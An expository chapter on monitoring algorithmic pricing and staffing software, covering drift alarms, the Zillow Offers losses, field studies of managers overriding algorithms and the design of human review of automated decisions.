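A model that passes every test in spring can be wrong by autumn because of drift, a change in the world such as a new competitor, a roadworks diversion or a rise in the cost of living. Each error may stay within its normal range even when the forecasts are all too high or all too low, so the invented chain needs an alarm based on the running total of the errors.

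One standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day, the chain subtracts the forecast from the actual number of customers, divides the result by the usual standard deviation of the error, subtracts 0.5 and adds what is left to a running total that never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 4. If customer numbers start running one standard deviation above the forecast, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and the alarm sounds after eight or nine days. A second total detects forecasts that are too high.

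Alarms also go off when nothing has changed. With these settings and independent, normally distributed errors, one total in one store gives a false alarm about once a year. Across 50 stores, that is about one a week, and managers who investigate a false alarm every week may stop looking. The chain could raise the threshold and accept slower detection, or react strongly only when alarms go off in several stores at once.

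An alarm needs a stop rule, which fixes in advance what reading will take authority away from the software. Without one, the decision falls to people who have just spent months on the launch and have reasons to wait another week. These are possible rules for the invented chain:

| What the chain watches | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the sales and cost data | More than 24 hours | The software stops changing prices; current prices stay |
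| CUSUM in one store | Above 4 | An analyst looks for the cause |
| CUSUM in ten stores in the same week | Above 4 | All rotas need a manager's approval |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval, last 200 store-days | Fewer than 164 | Rotas use the same week last year until somebody has corrected the model |

The rules should also apply when results are better than expected. If margins come in far above the forecast, the chain is making money from a model that predicts customer behavior poorly, and the next error may leave margins below the forecast.

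A fallback plan has to work when the software stops. Keeping the current prices is safe for a weekend, but after a month of rising costs some goods may sell at a loss. Managers who haven't written a rota for two years may struggle to write 50 by Wednesday, so the chain should practise using the plan. It should also decide who may restart the software and on what evidence.

Even a good alarm comes too late for some decisions, because the forecast can't be checked until long after the decision is made. A grocery chain learns each evening how many customers came, but a firm that buys a house may wait months to find out what it is worth.

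### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through Zillow Offers. It paid owners in cash, made repairs and resold the houses, so it had to estimate what a house would sell for later as well as what it was worth on the day of the offer. Zillow (2021) told investors on an earnings call that this meant forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that it had tested the idea on historical data and in simulations.

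Much of what is known about the pricing comes from shareholders who sued Zillow, and their complaint draws partly on accounts from former employees. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises the complaint, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage.

In that account, an owner who liked the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic valuation, asked for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the valuation, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change before then. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

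In the second quarter of 2021, the forecasts were wrong in Zillow's favour. The company aimed to keep its result per house within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of break-even, but it made 576. The 200-point range, which then chief operating officer Jeremy Wacksman called a "guardrail", was a target for average results and did not limit any single offer. Wacksman attributed a good part of the excess to rising house prices.

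According to the complaint, the model was underestimating those rises, so Zillow's offers were too low and it was missing its purchasing targets. In June it announced an update that let the Zestimate react faster to the market. It also began Project Ketchup, a drive to catch up with its competitors, in which it added "overlays" to the prices its algorithm and analysts had produced. The 2022 order gives the average increase between late spring and August as 4% to 8%. According to a later order, reprinted in Zillow's (2026) petition to the Supreme Court, purchasing managers added up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

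Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 in the third quarter. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, after losing about $118 million in the first half of the year, when market conditions were favorable.

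Zillow blamed the forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2021), he added that the business needed a large scale to make a consistent profit, but that operating at that scale with such volatile errors would tie up too much capital. According to figures Zillow (2021) gave on the call, its result per house had swung from a gain of 576 basis points to a loss of 500 to 700 basis points.

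The market had also slowed. A separate Fortune article (2021) cited Bank of America figures showing that annual sales growth in Zillow's price range fell from 48% to about 3%. Sales of houses under $250,000 were level with the previous year in May and 23% below it in September. This drift occurred while Zillow had thousands of unsold houses.

The shareholders blamed the overlays, rather than the algorithm, for the overpayment. They alleged that managers overruled the algorithm to buy more houses, while the company credited the growth to better models and strong demand. The size of the write-down makes this plausible. Spread over the 9,680 houses bought that quarter, it comes to about $31,000 each, or 8% of the roughly $387,000 that Zillow received per house sold, which is similar to the size of the alleged overlays. But the houses Zillow bought may have differed from those it sold, and a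 falling market could have produced the same loss.

The remaining explanation, which Zillow itself gave first, is that repairs were delayed. When it paused purchases in October, it cited a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour. The shareholders said Zillow had caused the shortage by paying contractors less for more work, until they turned jobs down. Whatever the cause, a delay makes a forecast less accurate, because a price estimate for three months ahead is a poor guide to a house that goes on sale after six.

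Even an unbiased forecast would have caused some overpayment. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a company disproportionately buys houses it has overvalued. A backtest on all houses sold in a city doesn't measure this effect, because it includes houses whose owners would have refused the company's offer.

No trial settled which explanation was right, and each side had an interest in its own version, because unpredictable prices would excuse the managers and secret overlays would not. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to pay the shareholders $212.5 million, subject to court approval. Zillow (2026) put its cost at $165 million after insurance. The company did not admit wrongdoing. According to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor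 class action*, Zillow's lawyers had argued that the company disclosed the risks of a venture that simply failed.

The explanations are compatible, and the causes probably made each other worse. The overlays raised the price Zillow paid for each house and the number it bought, the repair backlog kept the houses on its books for longer, and the market slowed before it could sell them. A cap on unsold houses would have limited the loss whichever cause mattered most, and Zillow could have applied it without waiting months for sale prices. To separate the causes, Zillow would need four figures for each house: the algorithm's price, the price after staff changed it, the number of days the house waited for repairs, and the final sale price. Any firm that lets managers change an algorithm's prices can keep the same record from the first day.

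## Deciding when managers may override the algorithm

Zillow's shareholders blamed managers who raised the algorithm's prices. But a manager can have a good reason to change a price. For example, she may know of a street festival that isn't in the sales data. Economists call such knowledge private information. Researchers have worked with several companies to find out whether managers use it when they override the algorithm.

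### Which car parts to keep in stock

One experiment, at a retailer of replacement car parts with stores across the United States, involved decisions about stock rather than price. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather, past sales and other data, and proposed removing poor sellers from the shelf. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these proposals.

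Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested buyers' overrides of the algorithm for 12 months on more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines two opposite results. Overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products new to the market. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, reports an increase of more than 23% on the new products. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of the parts were no longer new. A retailer that looked only at the overall effect would ban all overrides and lose the gain on new products.

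The researchers think the buyers did better with new parts because they could ask suppliers about them. A new part has no sales history, so the software has little to base a forecast on. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and order them from suppliers such as Bosch, which can see which parts are in demand before the retailer has sold many. Buyers said they talk to suppliers about this all the time.

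### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion shop, an algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, can deepen the discount but not reduce it. Their overrides covered about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised trials in which Zalando blocked some of these overrides. Three of the four authors worked for the company. The researchers scored each override in advance by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's models predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

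The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides from the lower-scoring half, to limit the risk to the business. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of their score. The table shows how blocking changed the results for products with an override.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Profit |
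|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half, first trial | +30% | −65% | +237% |
| All, second trial | +14% | −39% | −13%, possibly by chance |
| Lower-scoring half, second trial | +14% | −27% | +11%, possibly by chance |
| Higher-scoring half, second trial | +14% | −50% | −32% |

Blocking the better overrides cost Zalando about a third of its profit on those products. The 237% gain from blocking the worse ones is less impressive than it looks because the starting profit was small. At the managers' prices, one half of the products in that trial made a profit and the other half a loss. In the second trial, blocking similar overrides had no clear effect, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to having less data. Both trials were too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes, some of which may have needed a deeper discount later.

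Part of the damage probably came from managers setting the same discount in every country, while the algorithm set a separate one for each. Managers did this to keep the task manageable, since a category contains about 39,000 products on average. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries.

The company's own models could pick out the good overrides, even though an override is supposed to add something the models lack. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the guardrails, which limit how much the algorithm can change a price in one week, even when its forecast supports a bigger change. Managers may exceed that limit, and a high score then means that the forecast supports the manager's price.

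The score can fail when a manager knows something the forecast doesn't yet reflect. If she discounts a style because she has heard it is going out of fashion, the discount will get a low score even if it is right. A firm can use the score to decide which overrides to question, but it should let managers justify them with information the model lacks.

### Effort and habit

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that bought price recommendations from an outside company. The hotels were small and family-run, and their managers spent little of the week on pricing. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open another screen and type it in.

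The data cover about 14 months, with almost 6 million daily observations and about 60,000 bookings. The software changed its recommendation for a room about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every five weeks. When they did, they set it to exactly the recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. When they entered their own price, they changed it by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

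To explain this, Garcia and colleagues built a model in which profit falls with the square of the distance between the actual price and the best price. The best price depends on what the algorithm knows and on what the manager can find out, but finding out costs her time. She therefore ignores small changes in the recommendation. The company that designed the algorithm doesn't bear that cost and wants her to update more often, so it gains by exaggerating. If the algorithm's information calls for a price change of *x*, it recommends

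***r* = *x* / λ**

where λ is below 1. Garcia and colleagues estimate λ at 0.83 across the hotels, so the manager sees a 5% change as a 6% one. She allows for the exaggeration when she sets her own price, but not when she copies the recommendation.

Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the losses from wrong prices by at most 2%, counting the manager's effort as a cost. In a simulation, letting the algorithm set the prices itself reduced them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. By the model's estimates, the managers could have known more about the right price than the algorithm did, but they rarely took the time to find out. About 80% of the gain from letting the algorithm set prices came from changing them more often.

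These gains come from a simulation, not a trial. The researchers had no access to the algorithm and inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. But the inaction is visible in the raw data, so an unchanged price is poor evidence that a manager has considered it.

At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, one manager in each country decides the weekly markdowns during clearance sales. These managers used to look at how soon the stock would run out, and they merged price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. Zara then introduced software to recommend markdowns. A pilot in 2008 raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored the software and kept using their old method.

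*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance campaigns at Zara. In countries where Zara owned the shops, the probability that managers overrode the recommended price was 2.3% higher for each extra week needed to sell the stock and 6.8% higher for each extra price they had to set. Both patterns fit the old method. Franchise managers also overrode more often when stock was selling slowly, but with more prices to set they tended, if anything, to follow the software more. A heavy workload can thus lead to more or fewer overrides, and neither is a sign that managers have information the software lacks.

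Zara later showed managers on screen the revenue figure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect. When it also gave them a reference point for judging that figure, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Revenue also rose, which matters more because following a bad recommendation doesn't help the firm.

### Forecasts and rotas

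A forecast is easier to judge than a price because the firm soon learns the right answer. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) compared demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a large consumer-goods manufacturer supplied to a Chinese online retailer. For some products, people only set up the model, while for others they took part in some or all of the later steps. Human involvement improved accuracy most for long-range forecasts with low uncertainty and least for short-range forecasts with high uncertainty.

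This seems to contradict the car-parts experiment, where buyers did best with new products, whose sales are hard to predict. The results may differ because the uncertainty has different causes. News from a supplier can reduce uncertainty about a new part, but if daily sales vary at random, nobody has better information than the model, and a person who adjusts the forecast is reacting to noise. The studies also differ in method and outcome. Revilla and colleagues measured accuracy rather than profit, and they compared products matched on features such as price and turnover, which is weaker evidence than a random selection of stores.

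Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, studied why people overrule forecasts, using interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain. They found that bakers overrule the software deliberately. Sometimes bakers act on private information, such as what they can see, smell or feel but the software can't measure. At other times their reasons concern the craft of baking rather than economic efficiency. A baker might keep making a slow-selling rye loaf because she thinks a proper bakery should have one. Her choice would count as a mistake if decisions were scored on profit, though the owner may agree with her.

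The evidence on staffing is more favourable to managers, but there is less of it. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies shop managers who override software that forecasts demand and schedules staff. According to *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), this research shows how such overrides can make a store's labour more productive. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* still listed the study as a working paper in 2026, under a new title.

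An experiment outside retail supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm drew up the lists than when managers did. Assigning legal cases differs from filling shifts, but both depend on knowing the staff.

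Amazon, by contrast, plans to have its staffing software enforce limits on managers' changes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. The article describes managers who overrode, disabled or dodged the software, which recommends where to move workers. They complained that it missed what was happening on the warehouse floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, some managers found loopholes to add staff hours. The number of overrides doesn't show whether the managers or the software was right. To find out, Amazon would have to compare the software's staffing levels with the managers' on the same shifts.

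### When an override helps

Under the squared loss in the hotel model, a manager's override helps if it moves the price in the right direction by less than twice the amount needed. Suppose the best price for a jar of sauce is 20 cents higher than the software's price because the shop next door has closed for a week. A manager who knows this and raises the price by 20 cents removes the whole loss. If she raises it by 30 cents, she is still closer to the best price than the software was. If she raises it by more than 40 cents, she makes the loss larger.

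In general, if the software's price is off by *d* and the manager changes it by *a*, the override helps when

**(*d* − *a*)² < *d*²**

which is true when *a* has the same sign as *d* and is less than twice as large. Private information tells the manager which way to go. Overconfidence makes her go too far. If she overrides out of habit, or to save herself work, the direction has nothing to do with *d*, and she will make many good prices worse.

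Like most of the company studies, this test measures what overrides do for the firm. Managers at Zalando could only lower prices, so each blocked override meant a shopper saw a higher price. In the first trial, the extra profit came with prices about 30% higher.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) measured market prices in a laboratory experiment where participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control of its decisions. When people had these choices, algorithms raised prices much less, and in some cases lowered them. Overrides that keep prices down benefit customers, though sellers may regret them.

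### What the software learns from an override

An override also changes the data the software uses for its next forecast. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, argues that early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are valuable mainly when they correct its errors. Combining human and algorithmic pricing can work better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgment isn't too biased and differs enough from the algorithm's for the algorithm to learn from it.

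At the invented grocery chain, suppose the software has only ever charged €2.50 for a new sauce. If a manager charges €2.75 for a week, the chain learns how many jars it sells at that price. But if she raised the price because the shop next door was closed, the store may sell 95 jars instead of the usual 90. As with the ice cream on hot days, the chain should then add the closure to the data or leave the week out.

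*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) raises a related problem for software that learns by trying out prices, which is how to tell whose decision earned the result when a person overrides a recommendation. Its framework separates the recommended price from the price the owner charged. If the chain stored only the recommendation, the software would attribute the 95 sales to the recommended €2.50. The chain therefore needs to record both prices and the manager's reason for the override. A record of both prices would also have helped to explain Zillow's losses.

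### A rule for the invented chain

Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies let their software change prices within an agreed range, but changes outside it need approval. The invented chain can set limits on its managers' overrides too, based on what a manager is likely to know and who would suffer if she were wrong.

| Override | Rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the old price after an obvious error, such as €0.25 for €2.50 | Free | Speed matters and anyone can see the fault |
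| Refusing a price rise on infant formula or the cancellation of a shift | Free | The chain bears the cost; a customer or worker would bear the harm |
| Marking down damaged or ageing food in one store | Free, up to €200 a week | The manager can see the food |
| Changing the price of a product with less than 13 weeks of sales | Stated reason | The model has little history; a supplier or customer may have told the manager more |
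| Changing a price or adding staff for a local event | Stated reason and an end date | The event may be missing from the data |
| Changing the price of an established product without new information | Blocked | Habit is the likeliest cause |
| Adding a percentage to many prices to meet a target | Blocked | The target contains no information about demand |
| Taking a published shift away from a worker | Blocked unless she agrees | The worker bears the cost |
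| Crossing a guardrail | Blocked; only head office may change the limit | The limit protects against the manager's errors too |

A manager's reason for an override should name a fact, the products or hours it affects, and the date it stops being true. "The school across the road is closed on Thursday" is an acceptable reason, but "I know my customers" is too vague. The override ends on the stated date unless the manager renews it. Otherwise, a price she changed for one festival might stay in place all year.

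Managers should be able to give their reason for an override in a few seconds. If accepting a price takes one click and changing it takes two screens and a paragraph of text, managers who know something the algorithm doesn't will keep it to themselves, as the hotel managers seem to have done. A short list of common reasons to choose from would help, with occasional checks that the reasons given are true, for example that the school really was closed.

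Managers who are blocked from overriding the algorithm need someone to call. A store manager who thinks an established product is badly priced may be right, and an analyst at head office can lift the block if the manager points to something the model does not account for.

When managers keep overriding the algorithm for the same reason, the chain should stop relying on overrides. If they raise the bread order every Wednesday because of a street market, the chain should add market days to the forecasting data. If they keep lowering prices to match the shop around the corner, the chain can turn their knowledge into a guardrail that the software applies every time, as Chen and colleagues propose. Repeated changes to a rota may also mean that an input is wrong.

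### Scoring the overrides

The invented chain can score every change managers make to staffing levels, because it learns afterwards how many staff-hours each shift needed. In the earlier staffing example, an hour too few cost €45 and an hour too many cost €15. Suppose the software schedules 20 hours for a Saturday evening and the manager raises that to 24. If the store needs 23, the software's plan would have cost €135 and hers costs €15, so her change saves €120. If it needs only 19, the software's plan would have cost €15 and hers costs €75, so her change loses €60.

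One evening's result is little evidence of a manager's judgment. If only these two outcomes were possible, adding four hours would pay as long as more than a third of the evenings were busy. A manager who adds four hours every week will therefore be right on many evenings without knowing anything about them. The chain should compare her results with those of a simple rule that always adds four hours. If she does no better, it should build the extra hours into the software.

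To score a price change, the chain has to compare stores, as it did at the launch. If an override would affect all 50 stores, the chain can apply it in 25 chosen at random. Suppose a buyer wants to cut the price of the pasta sauce from €2.50 to €2.20, and each jar costs the chain €1.20. In a week, the stores with the cut sell 104 jars each and the others sell 90. The stores with the cut each take in more revenue (€229 against €225) but earn less gross margin (€104 against €117). A buyer who looks only at sales or revenue will think the cut worked, so the chain should agree on the measure before the trial starts.

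For overrides in single stores, the chain can ignore a random share of them and compare the results. Suppose managers make 400 such price changes in three months, the chain ignores 40 of them, and the weekly margin on a product varies with a standard deviation of €30. The standard error of the comparison is then

**€30 × √(1/360 + 1/40) = €5**

Even if overrides really add €6 a week each, an estimate of that size could easily arise by chance. Ignoring half of them would reduce the standard error to €3, but the chain would lose more good overrides. It could instead ignore fewer overrides and collect data for longer.

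The chain should tell managers that it will ignore some overrides, even if it doesn't tell them which. If they find out by accident, they may stop reporting what they know or look for loopholes. The chain should also score types of override rather than individual managers, because each manager makes too few for a fair comparison. If overrides for new products gain money for two quarters in a row, the chain can stop requiring a reason for them, and if overrides for local events lose money, it can ask for better evidence of the event.

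The lottery must leave out any override that corrects an obvious error or protects a customer or worker. The chain shouldn't cancel someone's shift at random to find out what keeping it would have cost. It can still record how often managers refuse cancellations and what the extra hours cost. If managers refuse most cancellations, the chain should change the objective that leads the algorithm to keep proposing them.

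## Designing a human review that catches errors

In a review, the firm sends a person a case to approve or reject, even if she has noticed nothing wrong, whereas an override begins when a manager disagrees with the software. Whether a reviewer catches an error depends on what the firm wants from her, how many cases she gets, what she sees on the screen and what she gains by looking closely.

### What the reviewer is there to do

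Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that person could play. The table applies them to the invented grocery chain.

| Role | What the person does at the invented chain | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches a price that rests on a wrong cost | Facts the model lacks, and time |
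| Resilience | Writes the rotas when the software fails | Regular practice |
| Justification | Tells a worker why she lost a shift | An understanding of how the software decided |
| Dignity | Listens to the worker's side | A conversation with her |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Authority over it |
| Stand-in | Shows regulators that the chain has done something | Only to be there |
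| Friction | Slows down a run of price rises | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have replaced | Only to be there |
| Interface | Deals with workers and customers on the software's behalf | Skill with people |

One person can fill several of these roles, but seldom all of them well. An analyst at head office with the suppliers' invoices can catch a wrong cost but never meets the cashier who lost a shift. The store manager can listen to the cashier, but if she spends ten minutes with each worker, she has no time left to check prices. It is also hard to combine slowing decisions down with correcting errors, because a reviewer who corrects errors has to get through her cases.

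The chain should therefore write down the main role of each review and judge the review by how well it fills that role. A hearing before a dismissal can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the decision, but a price check that lets wrong prices through has failed, even if people find it reassuring to have someone there.

A reviewer may need to correct three kinds of error. The software may have a fact wrong, apply a sensible rule to a case the rule doesn't fit, or treat one group of people worse than another. Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into this trap when they add a person wherever the software is weak and assume that she will supply what it lacks. Working with the software can also give her tasks that people do badly, such as staying alert when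 almost nothing goes wrong.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the algorithm's output.

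Inexperienced staff seem to be at greater risk. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites research on an AI system's suggestions in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Reviewers can also trust the software too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. These people also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer can undervalue the software and still fail to check it.

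In a study of hundreds of radiologists, those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without one, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* attributes the lack of improvement partly to double-counting. The AI's prediction was often based on the same information the radiologists had, but they treated it as separate evidence. Likewise, a pricing manager's agreement with a model adds little if both relied on the same sales records.

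People also fail to notice when the software is doing badly. In the experiments on release and loan decisions, Green and Chen found that participants did not rely on the model less when its predictions were worse. Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the predictions, so a firm can't assume that its reviewers will remove bias.

Even a reviewer who judges everything correctly may accept a bad proposal because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe her choice with a simple model. Let *A* be the chance that the software is right and *R* the chance that the reviewer is right if she works the case out herself. Working it out costs her λ in effort, and the difference between a right and a wrong result is worth *S* to her. She accepts the software's answer when

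***A* ≥ *R* − λ / *S***

Suppose a reviewer would be right 80% of the time if she worked a case out herself, and the software is right 75% of the time. If a right answer is worth €10 more to her than a wrong one and working the case out costs her €1 in effort, she accepts the software's answer whenever it has at least a 70% chance of being right. She therefore approves its answer, although the firm would get better results if she did the work herself. Time pressure makes this worse by raising the cost of her effort.

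### Paying someone to check software that is nearly always right

The obvious remedy is to pay reviewers for catching errors. Suppose checking an output costs a reviewer $1 of effort and always reveals any error, and she earns a bonus for each error she catches. If 10% of outputs are wrong, she has to check ten on average to earn one bonus, so the bonus must be at least $10 to cover her effort. If 1% are wrong, it must be at least $100.

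So far, the firm's average cost hasn't changed, because it pays the larger bonus less often. The cost rises if the firm can't tell errors the reviewer caught from outputs that were right all along, and so pays her for every correct result. At an error rate of 1%, she can approve everything unread and be right 99% of the time. Checking raises that by only one percentage point, so the firm has to pay $100 per correct result to make $1 of effort per output worthwhile. For 100 outputs, it would spend $10,000 to get $100 worth of checking. At an error rate of 10%, it would spend $1,000 for the same checking.

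Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a human-AI contracting paradox, in which the more reliable an AI is, the more it costs to keep people checking it. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this cost may rationally delay adopting better software, choose less reliable software that keeps its staff alert, or stop reviewing the AI's output and accept occasional failures.

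A better pay formula doesn't solve the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that pay proportional to the number of correct results must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the software's error rate. Other schemes based only on accuracy, such as a prize for a perfect week, might cost less. But even for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum pay grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and has no upper limit.

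These results depend on the assumption that reviewers care only about money and effort. A store manager may also check carefully because she takes pride in her work or will have to face the customers. Drawing on economic theory, Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails, but the experiments on pay give less clear results.

Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people online to identify distorted images within five minutes. Participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could accept the suggestion or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

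| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus made people look more independent but slightly reduced their accuracy. Many chose to solve an image themselves but then entered the AI's answer, and some said they did it for the money. A firm that rewards reviewers for changing or reworking proposals should expect the same behavior.

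The targeted bonus worked better. On images that people usually judge better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. But participants reported more mental strain and worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15 correctly judged images per person, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus.

Another test found no benefit from a bonus for accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters with one form of AI assistance were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% accurate without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also did not appear to reduce their over-reliance on the AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that extra pay helps when it directs people to cases where they can improve on the software, and that even then the gain is small.

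### Comparing the review with the software alone

A firm can easily convince itself that a human review works if it compares people using the algorithm only with people working alone, and not with the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). Across the 171 results where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

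Most pricing and scheduling systems don't use generative AI, and the analysis excluded simple predictive models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, is a closer match because most of its 370 results concern traditional AI. The pattern was the same, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone.

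The hypothetical chain already has the software, so it should compare reviewed decisions with what the software would have decided on its own. If it compares them with decisions managers make without software, the review will probably look good even if it makes the software's decisions worse.

Results varied widely between studies, and some of the differences suggest how to design a review. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work than when both did the same task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

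The invented chain could divide the work so that the reviewer confirms the supplier's cost and the pack size, which she can look up, and leaves the demand forecast to the model. She would no longer judge whether €2.75 is a good price for a jar of sauce.

### Which cases reach a person, and what she sees

The hypothetical chain can have its reviewers check only the 5% of its 30,000 weekly price changes with the widest prediction intervals. At two minutes each, checking these 1,500 changes takes 50 hours a week, compared with 1,000 hours for all 30,000.

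A wide interval means the model is unsure how much the store will sell, so errors should be more common there. Suppose 2% of all prices, or 600 a week, are wrong and a fifth of those errors are among the 1,500. The error rate in that group is then 8%, just above the roughly 7% at which reviewing a price change becomes worth the cost. Similarly, the best policy in a study by Agarwal and colleagues automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people.

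The other 480 errors are in prices to which the model assigns high confidence. If a supplier's file lists the cost of a case of twelve jars as the cost of one jar, the price can be far too high even when the sales forecast is accurate. The chain can look for such faults with simple rules, such as sending a reviewer every product whose unit cost has changed by more than 20%.

It should also send her a random sample of the remaining prices. A sample of 150 a week would take her five hours to review and contain two or three errors on average, too few to estimate the error rate for any one week. After three months, she could estimate roughly how many errors the routing misses.

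For a few serious decisions, the reviewer can record her own judgment before the screen shows the software's proposal, so that she doesn't start from its answer. This takes longer, so it suits cancelling a shift better than pricing a jar of sauce. To avoid double-counting, the screen should also show her facts that the model doesn't use, such as the supplier's invoice, a competitor's price or a message from the worker. According to Wharton, a slightly weaker AI that uses different information from the reviewer's can sometimes produce better joint results than a stronger one.

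The layout of the information also affects whether reviewers catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither of the two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control. A price reviewer should be able to see the old price, the new price and the change in cost without searching for them.

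Two minutes per case is an average, and the reviewer should be free to spend ten on a hard case. When the number of cases rises, the chain should keep the average time per case the same and send her a smaller share of the cases, dropping the least risky first. She also needs the authority to stop a price without asking the person whose margin target depends on it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

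Most of these choices are guesses until the chain knows how many errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this by planting errors in some of the cases they review. Yin and colleagues call these planted cases sentinel tasks and also propose them as a solution to the pay problem.

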